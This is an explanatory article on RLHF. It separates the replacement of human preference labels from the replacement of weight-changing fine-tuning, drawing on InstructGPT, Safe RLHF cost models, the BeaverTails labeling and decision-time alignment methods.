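# The difference between replacing human feedback and replacing reinforcement-learning fine-tuning

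## What are the separate parts of RLHF?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system to produce outputs that people prefer. People compare the system's outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. The method suits tasks that are hard to define but easy to judge. For example, few people could write a formula for a good summary, but most can tell which of two summaries is better.

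Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method's modern form to 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games using people's choices between clips of play. Researchers began applying the method to language models in 2019, and it became widely known after OpenAI announced that it had trained ChatGPT this way.

RLHF combines human feedback, which is data on what people think of a system's outputs, with reinforcement learning, a kind of training that changes the system itself. A model connects the two by turning people's judgments into scores that the training uses.

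### Policies, weights and decision time

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To produce an answer, software draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers. The largest version of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights.

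In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. The aim of training is to find a policy that collects a high reward. Lambert illustrates this with a thermostat. The situation is the temperature of the room, the action is to turn the heater on or off, and the thermostat earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. It starts by switching at random and over many trials settles on a sensible rule, such as "on below 70, off otherwise". With a language model, the situation is the prompt, the action is the complete answer, and the policy is the model itself. The reward is the difficult part because no instrument measures how good an answer is the way a thermometer measures temperature, so developers have to build one out of people's judgments.

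Developers first pretrain a language model by having it predict the next token across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is any later training that changes the weights, whether by imitating examples or by reinforcement learning. When training ends, the weights normally stay fixed and people start using the model. Decision time is when the finished model is answering a prompt or choosing an action. Papers more often call this "inference time" or "test time". *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses "inference-time" for methods that act while a frozen (fixed-weight) model is generating text.

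### The demonstrations

The standard historical example of RLHF is InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI made from GPT-3 to follow users' instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three stages of their training. Lambert treats these stages as the canonical recipe, although developers have since added many more rounds of training and other kinds of feedback.

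OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It chose them partly by how well they spotted sensitive text and how closely their rankings of answers matched the researchers' own. In the first stage, these labelers wrote answers to about 13,000 training prompts to demonstrate the behavior OpenAI wanted. They also wrote most of the prompts, because customers rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3.

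OpenAI then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the demonstrations by supervised learning, which raises the probability of each token in the labeler's answer, given the tokens before it. Each demonstration gives the model only one answer to imitate. Comparisons add information about which other answers would be nearly as good or much worse.

### The comparisons and the reward model

For the second stage, labelers saw a prompt and four to nine answers, most of them from the supervised model. They rated each answer from 1 to 7 and then ranked the whole set. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each prompt yielded 6 to 36 pairs. With about 33,000 training prompts, this gives roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before the team dropped ties. Each remaining pair is a preference label, a record of which of two outputs a judge chose.

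The labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group, whom OpenAI hired only to check the results, agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues call these rates quite high for such a complex task, and they are close to the 73% that researchers had reached among themselves in earlier work on summaries. To save money, OpenAI had only one person label most comparisons, so the typical label records one person's choice, and another labeler would have chosen differently more than a quarter of the time. The choices also depended on the instructions. OpenAI told labelers to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness for the training data, and reversed that order for the final evaluations.

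The reward model is a model that learns to predict these choices and, in doing so, to score how good an output is. OpenAI took a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion weights and replaced its last layer, which outputs token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. The link between that number and the labelers' choices is a statistical model from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every item has some positive strength, and that the chance of A beating B is A's share of their combined strength. If the strength of an item is $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its score, the formula becomes

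$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that a judge prefers A to B, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one, two or three points gives 73%, 88% or 95%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities. This allowed OpenAI to shift the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero.

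Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer that the labeler preferred and $y_l$ the other one. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and the weights move further to correct it. One practical difficulty was that each answer turns up in several pairs from the same ranking. When the team shuffled all pairs together, the reward model overfitted, meaning that it fitted its training examples at the expense of new ones, after a single pass through the data. Processing all the pairs from a prompt together solved this.

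To test how well reward models predict people's preferences, Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained the models on data from four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the choices made by labelers in the fifth group and 72.4% of those made by labelers in the training set, which is roughly how often labelers agree with one another.

### Reinforcement learning against the reward model

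In the third stage, the reward model's weights stay fixed and the policy's weights change. The policy begins as a copy of a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations. Training software picks a prompt, the policy writes an answer, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. OpenAI ran this loop for 256,000 answers, in batches of 512. The prompts came from about 31,000 that customers had sent, so the policy answered each one about eight times.

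The loop does not simply chase the highest score. Its objective, in the usual notation, is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

- $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights, the only thing that training may change, and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy with those weights.
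- $x$ is a prompt from the collection $D$, and $y$ is an answer that the policy produces for it.
- $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for that answer.
- $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, here over prompts and over the policy's answers.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy as it was before reinforcement learning.
- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the reference model.
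- $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. InstructGPT used 0.02.

The divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over answers from the current policy. If training has made an answer 100 times as probable as it was under the reference model, its log ratio is the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6. With $\beta = 0.02$, the penalty is about 0.09, so the answer needs about 0.09 more points of reward to offset it. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

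The penalty exists because the reward model only approximates the labelers' judgments. It was trained on a limited set of answers, so a policy optimized hard against it can find odd answers that score well but that no labeler would choose. Over-optimization means optimizing a learned score so hard that real quality falls while the score still rises. For InstructGPT, OpenAI also mixed in some next-token training on GPT-3's original data, because reinforcement learning alone had lowered the model's results on several public language tests.

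Labelers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of the largest GPT-3 85% of the time. A better measure of what the later stages add is the match against a model of the same size that had only learned from demonstrations, which InstructGPT won about 73% of the time. That figure credits the comparisons and the reinforcement learning jointly, since the policy received both, and it cannot divide the gain between them. The computing bill was small next to pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues put it at 60 petaflop/s-days for the largest InstructGPT model, 4.9 for its supervised counterpart and 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that performs a million billion operations a second.)

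### Where people act

People's judgments enter the training at two points, when labelers write the demonstrations and when they rank the answers the reward model learns from. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the public announcement of InstructGPT, adds that the labels also reflect the views of the company's researchers, who wrote instructions for the labelers and gave them feedback on specific examples.

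People give no feedback during the reinforcement-learning loop. Its prompts come, in the paper's words, "without any human labels", and nobody grades the 256,000 answers that the policy writes during training. PPO receives the reward model's score and the drift penalty, which software computes from the probabilities of the policy and the reference model. PPO would run the same way wherever the score came from. Between runs, developers may collect new human comparisons of the latest policy's answers, train a new reward model on them and start the loop again, but most of InstructGPT's comparisons were of answers from the supervised models.

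When a user sends a prompt, the policy alone produces the answer. Any influence the reward model had is already in the policy's weights.

### Cost models

A single score for how good an answer is has to cover both how helpful and how harmless it is. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) had labelers judge the two separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harmlessness judgments.

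A cost model has the same design as a reward model. It takes in a prompt and an answer, outputs one number, and learns from pairs through the Bradley-Terry formula. The difference is that the "winner" of each pair is the more harmful answer, so a higher cost means a worse output. Dai and colleagues also had labelers mark each answer as safe or unsafe, and an extra term in the loss uses those marks to give the scale a meaningful zero, with unsafe answers above it and safe ones below. (The general word for a model that rates outputs, whether for quality or for harm, is scorer.)

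In their example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and mentions the legal consequences, while the other gives an orderly, complete response to the request. The compliant answer should get the higher reward, because it does more of what the user asked, and also the higher cost.

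## What are the two claims, and why are they easily confused?

A proposal to replace RLHF can mean two things, because RLHF combines human feedback with reinforcement-learning fine-tuning. The labels claim is that developers no longer need human judgments to teach a system what is good or harmful. The weights claim is that developers no longer need to change the policy's weights, because software can use a learned cost at decision time.

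The weights claim has little to do with labels, because the reinforcement-learning stage of RLHF uses no additional ones. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) notes that this stage needs only prompts and the reward model. Suppose OpenAI had skipped reinforcement learning when it made InstructGPT and, for each user prompt, had used the reward model to pick the best of several answers from the supervised model. OpenAI would have saved the computing that PPO took, but it would still have needed all of the labelers' rankings and demonstrations.

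The labels claim can also hold while the weights claim fails. A developer could have a language model rank the outputs, train the reward model on those rankings and run PPO as before. No human labeler would have compared outputs, but training would still change the policy's weights.

### The four combinations

Judgments can come from people or from a model, and the policy's weights can change or stay fixed. Researchers have built all four combinations.

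| | Training changes the policy's weights | The policy's weights stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| People judge the outputs | RLHF, as in InstructGPT | Best-of-N with a cost model that learned from human labels |
| A model judges the outputs | Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | Self-evaluation by a frozen model, as in RAIN |

In best-of-N, the policy writes N answers and software returns the one that the scorer rates best. If the scorer is a cost model, that is the answer with the lowest cost. With the cost model that Dai and colleagues built, their labelers' views on harm would determine which answer the user sees, even if the policy had never been trained on those views. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model makes the judgments and training then changes the policy.

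*RAIN* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023) uses neither human labels nor fine-tuning. Instead, a frozen model rates its own partial answers for harm and backs up when the rating is poor. *REAR* (2026) also avoids both, using a score computed only from the base model's own probabilities. People still have some influence on such systems. In RAIN, for instance, they write the prompt that asks the model whether a response is harmful. The claim that a method replaces human labels is only about judgments of particular outputs, so it can be true even when people still write the instructions.

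*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) similarly distinguishes where the judgments come from and whether the model's weights are updated. It describes preference data "annotated by human beings or AI", and it separates decision-time methods from RLHF and RLAIF because decision-time methods don't update the model's parameters. Its first research question is which kinds of reward a system can learn for use at decision time "given access only to the preference data". The theory therefore assumes that a person or an AI has already compared outputs, even though the model's weights stay fixed.

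Judgments don't have to come from people or language models. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh et al., 2025) presents InferenceGuard, a method for steering a frozen model toward safe answers. The paper lists human feedback, feedback from the task or from a verifier (a program that checks an answer), and pre-trained reward models as possible sources of the method's rewards and costs. Pre-trained reward models are an odd item on that list because they also learned from judgments, whether by people or by something else. A developer who downloads one avoids the labeling only because another team has already done it.

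### No reinforcement learning, no fine-tuning, no training

Papers on alternatives to RLHF variously advertise that they need no reinforcement learning, no fine-tuning or no training. These are three different statements.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no reinforcement learning. It adjusts the policy's weights directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) describes such methods as replacing reinforcement learning with supervised learning on preference data, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* calls them "cheaper but still weight-updating". A team that switches from PPO to DPO changes its training algorithm but still fine-tunes the policy, and if people supplied the preference labels before, they still do.

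"No fine-tuning" usually means only that the policy wasn't fine-tuned. *Aligning LLMs on a Budget* (2025) explains that most decision-time methods count as "tuning-free" because they don't fine-tune the target model's policy, though developers may well have trained something else. Ji and colleagues, for example, don't change the language model's weights, but in one version of InferenceGuard they train a critic, a small network that takes the language model's internal states as input and helps choose among possible continuations. *PITA* (2025) removes the reward model and steers the frozen language model with a separate guidance policy. That policy learns from preference feedback, so the method still depends on preference judgments.

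"No training" is the strongest of these statements. Li and colleagues say RAIN involves no training, gradient computation or parameter updates, and no additional data. But this covers only what the method itself adds. The frozen model was already trained before RAIN used it, and one of the models they tested, LLaMA-2-chat, had also been through RLHF at Meta.

A method that trains nothing does no fine-tuning, and a method that does no fine-tuning does no reinforcement learning on the policy, but neither inference works in reverse. A method can fit any of these three descriptions whether or not it uses human judgments. For example, an editor who asks a chatbot for ten drafts and sends out the best one has trained nothing, but the selection depends entirely on the editor's judgment.

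### LeCun's interview and slogan

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, is a prominent critic of both reinforcement learning and fine-tuning as ways to control AI systems. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he explained what he would do instead.

LeCun asked Fridman to imagine a large neural network that takes in a prompt and a proposed answer and outputs one number, which is zero if the answer is good and large if it is bad. To answer a question, the system would search for an answer that makes this number as small as possible. LeCun stressed that he was talking about inference and that the system "has been trained already". He set aside "for a moment" how to train the network to tell good answers from bad ones, which is the part the labels claim depends on.

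One way to train a network that gives better answers lower numbers is to show it good answers and push the number down, then show it bad answers and push the number up. LeCun said that RLHF already does this, since a reward model is an objective function that rates answers, and added that "we're just not using it for inference, we're just using it for training". That was too sweeping even in 2024, because Ji and colleagues cite work from 2020 and 2021 that used best-of-N, in which a reward model picks among answers at inference. LeCun said he preferred training that uses only good answers and limits how many others can get a low number. This would remove the need for bad examples, but someone or something would still have to supply the good ones.

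Fridman then asked why RLHF had transformed language models. "What's had the transformational effect is human feedback," LeCun replied, and he pointed out that some uses of it involve no reinforcement learning. He explained that people rate several answers, and developers train an objective function to predict the ratings, then use it to fine-tune the system. He compared this function with the objective he had described earlier and said, "I think it would be much more efficient to use it for planning."

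In that sentence, "it" refers to an objective that has learned to predict human ratings. LeCun was proposing that the system use the ratings at decision time instead of during fine-tuning. He was making the weights claim without the labels claim, and had just credited human feedback for RLHF's success.

LeCun's remark about efficiency is an opinion, and he offered no measurements for it. It also doesn't cover every way of using a score at decision time. Elsewhere in the interview he called it "incredibly wasteful" to generate many candidate answers and select the best, as best-of-N does, because the model has to run once for each candidate. He had in mind a system that forms an internal representation of an answer, improves it step by step by following the gradient of the cost, and only then turns it into text. Results for best-of-N are therefore weak evidence about whether he was right.

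Later in the conversation he proposed building guardrails into the objective, such as a requirement to obey people unless doing so would hurt others. He expected designers to get some guardrails wrong and correct them after the system did something unexpected. People would still decide what counts as bad behavior, though they might do it by writing and revising objectives instead of comparing pairs of answers.

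LeCun's slogan, which calls for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", is less informative than the interview. It appears in *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), the slides for a lecture at Harvard that March. He also recommended abandoning reinforcement learning in favor of model-predictive control, in which a system predicts the results of possible actions and picks the sequence with the lowest cost. Both recommendations are about how the system arrives at its behavior, and the slides contain almost nothing about where the cost comes from. LeCun described the guardrails as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety", but "immutable" only means that the terms don't change. Either a hand-written rule or a cost model trained on a million human labels and then frozen could meet that description.

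LeCun's 2022 paper on the same architecture gives a partial answer. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes its description of one part of the cost as "hard-wired (immutable, non trainable)", which suggests that this part comes from engineers more than from labelers. He repeated the slogan in a February 2025 talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, and added that fine-tuning is "the case for LLMs" (large language models). His company, AMI Labs, now promises "controllable and safe" systems on its website, without the contrast with fine-tuning.

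### Wording that joins labels to fine-tuning

Anyone who thinks of fine-tuning as the step that uses human feedback could easily take "not by fine-tuning" to mean "without human feedback". The name RLHF makes this confusion more likely because it combines a kind of training, reinforcement learning, with a kind of data, human feedback, so "replacing RLHF" sounds like one change.

Specialists shorten it further. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk at Cornell in November, Lambert (2026) listed three ways to optimize a model after pretraining, one of which was "preference finetuning / human feedback / RLHF". Preference fine-tuning changes weights, while human feedback is data that developers can use with or without changing the policy. Lambert clearly knows this, because a few slides later he listed InstructGPT's steps separately, with the human comparisons beside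 the reward model and PPO on its own line. The shorthand works for an audience that already knows the steps, but a newcomer could take the three terms for synonyms.

Introductions to papers on decision-time methods often have a similar problem. Ji and colleagues first say that the traditional approach "involves fine-tuning the model on human-labeled preference data". They then object that RLHF is costly and can overfit, partly because it modifies the model's weights, and turn to methods that leave the weights fixed. They object to the fine-tuning, but because the opening phrase mentions human labels alongside it, a reader could easily assume that both have gone until a later passage lists human feedback among the possible sources of the costs. *PITA* similarly opens with "fine-tuning with human feedback" as its example of what to avoid, although it later explains that reward models typically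 learn from human-labeled preferences.

In RAIN's introduction, Li and colleagues bundle the two requirements together, writing that RLHF, RLAIF and DPO all require fine-tuning and "demand considerable amounts of meticulously human-annotated data". This is inconsistent with their related-work section, which says that RLAIF replaces human feedback with AI feedback.

*SAFEINFER* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2025) instead confuses training time with inference time. Its paragraph on making models safer at inference time "without retraining" includes RLHF and cites the InstructGPT paper. But InstructGPT's reward model was used during training, which changed the policy's weights.

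*A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to confusing the weights claim with the labels claim. It defines training-free methods as ones that don't modify the model's parameters. Among their advantages, it lists that they "often require no labeled datasets", unlike supervised fine-tuning, and among their drawbacks, that training-free alignment "cannot leverage extensive alignment data". Both statements fit methods that only change the prompt, such as one that uses three examples and a system prompt, but not several others in the survey. In GenARM and CARDS, for example, a reward model guides a frozen language model, and reward models are trained on alignment data, often a great deal of it. The survey even includes Aligner, which trains a separate model to correct the first one's answers.

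However, Pan and colleagues do not claim that a frozen policy makes human judgments unnecessary. They qualify their claim with "often", and they compare against the datasets for supervised fine-tuning. The wording in all these works makes the mistaken inference easy to draw, but none of them argues for it.

### Questions to ask of a proposal

Names such as "tuning-free" and "RLHF alternative" are poor guides to what a method has replaced. These questions are more useful:

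- Who or what judged the examples that the scorer learned from?
- Whose weights did training change, and when?
- When does software read the score?

Finding out who judged the examples may require going back several steps. If a method uses a downloaded cost model, the answer is in the documentation of that model's training data and may not appear in the paper about the method. If the scorer is a rule or a program, it may have had no training examples, and what matters is who wrote it.

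The timing of weight changes matters because a frozen policy may already have had a lot of training. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* notes that the reference model is usually either a pretrained model or one that has had supervised fine-tuning. In some experiments it has had much more training than that. Ji and colleagues report that InferenceGuard made 100% of answers safe with Beaver-7B-v3, which Dai and colleagues had already fine-tuned with Safe RLHF, and 91.04% with Alpaca-7B, which had no such safety training. InferenceGuard changed neither model's weights, but only the Alpaca result shows what it can do without earlier safety fine-tuning.

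Methods that otherwise look identical can differ in when they use the score. A developer can draw 16 answers from a policy and keep the one the cost model scores lowest. If the software sends that answer to the user, this is best-of-N, and the policy doesn't change. If the developer adds the answer to a training set and fine-tunes the policy on it, this is rejection sampling, which Lambert's slides list beside PPO and DPO as a way to optimize a model. Both methods can use the same cost model and the same human labels.

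## Where does a learned cost model get its idea of harm?

Dai and colleagues built their cost model from LLaMA-7B, a pretrained language model from Meta. Its weights already held a lot of information about language, including which subjects people tend to call dangerous. But the layer that outputs the score was new and began with random weights, so the scores had nothing to do with harm until the researchers trained the model on labels from people.

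The labels came from a group at Peking University that was also making BeaverTails, a public dataset of questions and answers with safety labels. The two projects used the same labeling procedure and the same 14 kinds of harm, and both papers report that the first cost model classified answers as safe or unsafe with 95.62% accuracy. A year later the group released a second dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, whose labelers had help from GPT-4.

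### The labelers and their instructions

The questions in *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) came from earlier red-teaming datasets, in which people had tried to provoke chatbots into harmful answers. (The first author is Jiaming Ji, not the Ji who led the work on InferenceGuard.) Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B that follows instructions, wrote several answers to each question. A data-labeling company, AIJet Data, supplied about 70 full-time workers with a college-level education and good English. Some 200 candidates took a test for the job, and those who passed had matched the researchers' own answers at least 90% of the time.

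Labeling had two stages. In the first, a worker read a question and an answer together and checked them against the 14 categories, which include violence, privacy violation, self-harm and "Controversial Topics, Politics". The pair counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. A pair with a dangerous question could therefore count as safe if the answer removed the risk.

In the second stage, workers ranked several answers to the same question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For helpfulness, they had to ignore law and morality, so a more detailed plan for a crime ranked higher. For harmlessness, they had to put every safe answer above every unsafe one. Among safe answers, one that gave advice or explained the law ranked above a bare refusal.

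Workers originally made all the judgments in one pass, and they disagreed with the researchers about matters such as how an assistant should discuss gun control or the legalization of marijuana. The researchers rejected every batch for the first two weeks. Over two months, agreement in quality checks rose from 60–70% to 88–92%, largely because of the two-stage procedure. These checks compared the workers' labels with the researchers' standards, so the improvement shows that workers had learned the researchers' definition of harm, and another team could have taught them a different one.

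### GPT-4's part in the second dataset

Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to help label the *PKU-SafeRLHF* dataset because workers had remained inconsistent even after extensive training, and because checking their labels had become the main bottleneck in BeaverTails. GPT-4 read each question and answer, recommended labels and explained its reasoning. A worker then made the final judgment with that recommendation in view.

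GPT-4 also did the first quality check. It inspected 20% of the labeled data, and the team sent back any batch in which fewer than 80% of the inspected labels passed. Human inspectors and then researchers checked smaller samples of what remained.

| | BeaverTails (2023) | PKU-SafeRLHF (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety labels | 333,963, on 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs | About 265,000 question-answer pairs |
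| Comparisons | 361,903 each for helpfulness and harmlessness | About 166,800 |
| Labelers | About 70 | 28 |
| Harm categories | 14 | 19, with three levels of severity |
| Source of questions | Earlier red-teaming datasets | Language models wrote about 78% |
| AI help with labeling | None | GPT-4 recommended labels and made the first check |

GPT-4 agreed with the researchers on 86.2% of items, and the workers agreed with the researchers on 83.8%. GPT-4 and the workers agreed with each other on 82.3%. These figures may overstate how often people and GPT-4 would agree independently, because workers normally saw GPT-4's recommendation before they decided. Seeing the same recommendations could also have made workers more consistent with one another. The dataset therefore mixes human and GPT-4 judgments, because people made the final decision on each label but GPT-4 influenced their choices.

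### How often labelers agreed

In BeaverTails, where workers had no such advice, they agreed 81.68% of the time on whether an answer was safe. But when they compared two answers, they agreed only 62.39% of the time on which was more helpful and 60.91% on which was more harmless. Random choices would agree 50% of the time.

Dai and colleagues' labelers did somewhat better, agreeing 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Agreement fell to 61.65% when they gave a single preference combining the two, which the team gives as one argument for separate reward and cost models. Even the separate judgments were less consistent than those of InstructGPT's labelers, who agreed 72.6% of the time. Some of the agreement on safety may come from the rule that safe answers rank above unsafe ones. If so, labelers agreed less than 66.53% of the time when both answers were safe or both were unsafe.

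### From labels to a cost

Safe RLHF's cost model learns from the comparisons and the safe/unsafe labels at once. For one pair of answers, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(C(x,y_w)-C(x,y_l)\big)\;-\;\log \sigma\big(s_w\,C(x,y_w)\big)\;-\;\log \sigma\big(s_l\,C(x,y_l)\big)$$

- $x$ is the question, $y_w$ the answer that the labeler ranked as more harmful, and $y_l$ the other answer.
- $C$ is the cost model's score.
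- $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the safety labels of the two answers, with +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless.

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss for the comparison. Suppose the model scores answer A at 1.5 and answer B at 0. Since $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, the model gives A an 82% chance of being the answer a labeler calls more harmful. If the labeler chooses A, the loss is $-\log 0.82$, or 0.20, and training widens the gap between the scores slightly. If the labeler chooses B, the loss is $-\log 0.18$, or 1.70, and training narrows the gap, with a gradient about four and a half times as large. The answers and scores are the same in both cases, so the labeler's choice alone determines whether the gap widens or narrows.

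This term depends only on the gap between the scores, so a comparison can't establish whether either answer is acceptable. If training added three points to both scores, the first term would still be 0.20. The other two terms prevent this drift. Suppose the labeler marked A harmful and B harmless. With the original scores, the two label terms are 0.20 for A and 0.69 for B, so the total loss is about 1.10. After the shift, A's term falls to 0.01 but B's rises to 3.05, bringing the total to about 3.26. Training would therefore push B's score back down.

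Dai and colleagues explain the label terms as comparisons with an imaginary answer on the border between safe and unsafe. Marking an answer harmful amounts to ranking it as more harmful than this borderline answer, and marking it harmless amounts to ranking it as less harmful. Nobody has to write the borderline answer, because its cost is zero by definition.

The zero point makes a rule such as "keep the cost below zero" meaningful, whether developers apply it during fine-tuning or at decision time. Ji, Hong and colleagues tested the zero point of a cost model trained with their own data. They asked people to grade answers for safety on a scale where 3 or lower meant unsafe. A cost of zero corresponded to a grade between 3 and 4, so the model's border between safe and unsafe roughly matched the human one.

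Over three rounds of Safe RLHF, in which labelers judged answers from successively newer policies, the cost models correctly predicted 74% to 76% of the comparisons in the test data. They matched the labelers' choices more often than the labelers matched one another, because a model can learn the majority view while any one labeler may depart from it. If two randomly chosen labelers agree 66.53% of the time, a model that always predicted the majority choice would match at most about 79% of individual choices. The cost models were close to that limit, so much of their remaining error may have come from disagreement among the labelers.

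### A cost model without comparisons

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that comparisons are a bad way to teach a cost model about safety. A labeler who compares two harmless answers still has to rank one as more harmful, and training then raises that answer's cost, perhaps above zero. They also point out that the number of comparisons grows faster than the number of safety labels. Ten answers would give 45 comparisons but only ten labels, so they expect the comparisons to outweigh the labels in training.

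Pandit and colleagues give a toy example with two safe answers, one of which labelers always rank as slightly more harmful. The safer answer has a fixed score of −0.9. They calculate that with about five answers in the set, the best score for the other one is +0.1, which would mark it as unsafe.

But this calculation counts safety labels once per answer, whereas the loss in Safe RLHF counts them once per pair. An answer that appears in four comparisons has its label counted four times, so the comparisons can't outnumber the labels. With equal numbers of each, the comparison pushes the second answer's score $C$ up with strength $\sigma(-0.9-C)$, and the label pushes it down with strength $\sigma(C)$. The two balance at −0.45, on the safe side of zero. The toy example therefore shows a danger of giving labels too little weight, which Safe RLHF's published loss avoids.

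Pandit and colleagues tested Safe RLHF's cost model on 1,000 examples from its own test data. It caught all 534 unsafe answers but also flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones. Their own model, trained on the same training data, flagged only 22 of the safe answers and missed eight unsafe ones. They attribute the false alarms to keywords. In one example, a user asks how a character in a book could pick a lock, and the answer recommends calling a locksmith. Safe RLHF's model gave this answer a cost of 0.80, which counts as unsafe.

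The counts on the 1,000 examples imply an accuracy of 57.8%, which is hard to reconcile with the 85% to 96% that Dai and colleagues reported for their three cost models. A different model version, input format or threshold could explain some of the gap. Ji, Hong and colleagues also found that a cost score of zero falls near people's own border between safe and harmful, so it is unlikely that this kind of training always produces so many false alarms.

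Pandit and colleagues' replacement is a classifier. It learns from single answers that carry the label "safe" or "unsafe", and it outputs a number between 0 and 1, where higher means more likely to be unsafe. They describe the dataset as "strictly human-labeled". It has about 3,680 question-answer pairs, of which they used 2,500 for training:

- A human expert wrote and labeled about 2,280.
- GPT, DeepSeek and other language models generated 650, and people reviewed and labeled all of them.
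- The team selected 550 from the Safe RLHF dataset.
- Another 200 use jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into ignoring its safety training.

The method therefore drops comparisons of harm but keeps human judgments of harm. It also keeps human comparisons of helpfulness, which train the reward model, and it still fine-tunes the policy with PPO. Even the classifier relies indirectly on some human comparisons, because the team built it from LLaMA-2-7B-chat, which Meta had already trained with RLHF.

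The classifier's own training data has no preference labels, so it is too strong to say that a learned cost needs human preference labels, even for cost models that learn entirely from human judgments.

It isn't clear that dropping the comparisons makes a better cost model. Ji, Liu and colleagues replaced the cost model with 14 yes/no classifiers, one for each category of harm. After fine-tuning with the better of two such versions, GPT-4 judged the policy's answers less harmful than Alpaca-7B's in 64.50% of cases, compared with 82.57% for the cost model that had also learned from comparisons. But when Pandit and colleagues replaced only the cost model in Safe RLHF, the share of answers that human reviewers called safe rose from 64.0% to 75.3%. The studies used different data, classifiers and starting models, so neither isolates the effect of the comparisons.

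### Disagreement in the labels

Ji, Liu and colleagues found that workers on BeaverTails gave different safety labels about 18% of the time. In the first release, with about 30,000 question-answer pairs, only one worker labeled each pair, so the data don't show which labels another worker would have changed. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) estimates that a different human team might change 3,000 to 6,000 labels. It bases this on having several language models label BeaverTails, where any two disagreed on 10–20% of the items, and on earlier studies that found more disagreement among people than among models. The estimate extrapolates from models to people, but it is consistent with the 18% measured directly among workers.

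Disagreement among labelers also affects what the scores mean. If 70% of labelers would rank A as more harmful than B, the comparison loss is lowest when A scores 0.85 points higher. If 95% would, it is lowest when A scores 2.94 points higher. The gap reflects how consistently labelers would pick A, not how much more harmful A is. An answer that nearly everyone finds slightly more harmful can get a larger gap than one that most people find appalling and the rest find harmless.

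The loss also treats a consistent minority like random error. If 30% of labelers always see a certain kind of joke as harmless because of where they grew up, the model learns the same gap as if everyone answered carelessly 30% of the time.

### Cultural assumptions

Ji, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their workers had similar cultural backgrounds, which could narrow the range of preferences in the data. The BeaverTails guidelines also contain assumptions about harm. They count encouraging users to take part in demonstrations as violence and incitement. They class strong subjective opinions on controversial topics as unsafe, and give eating dog meat and commenting on the Chinese government as examples of such topics.

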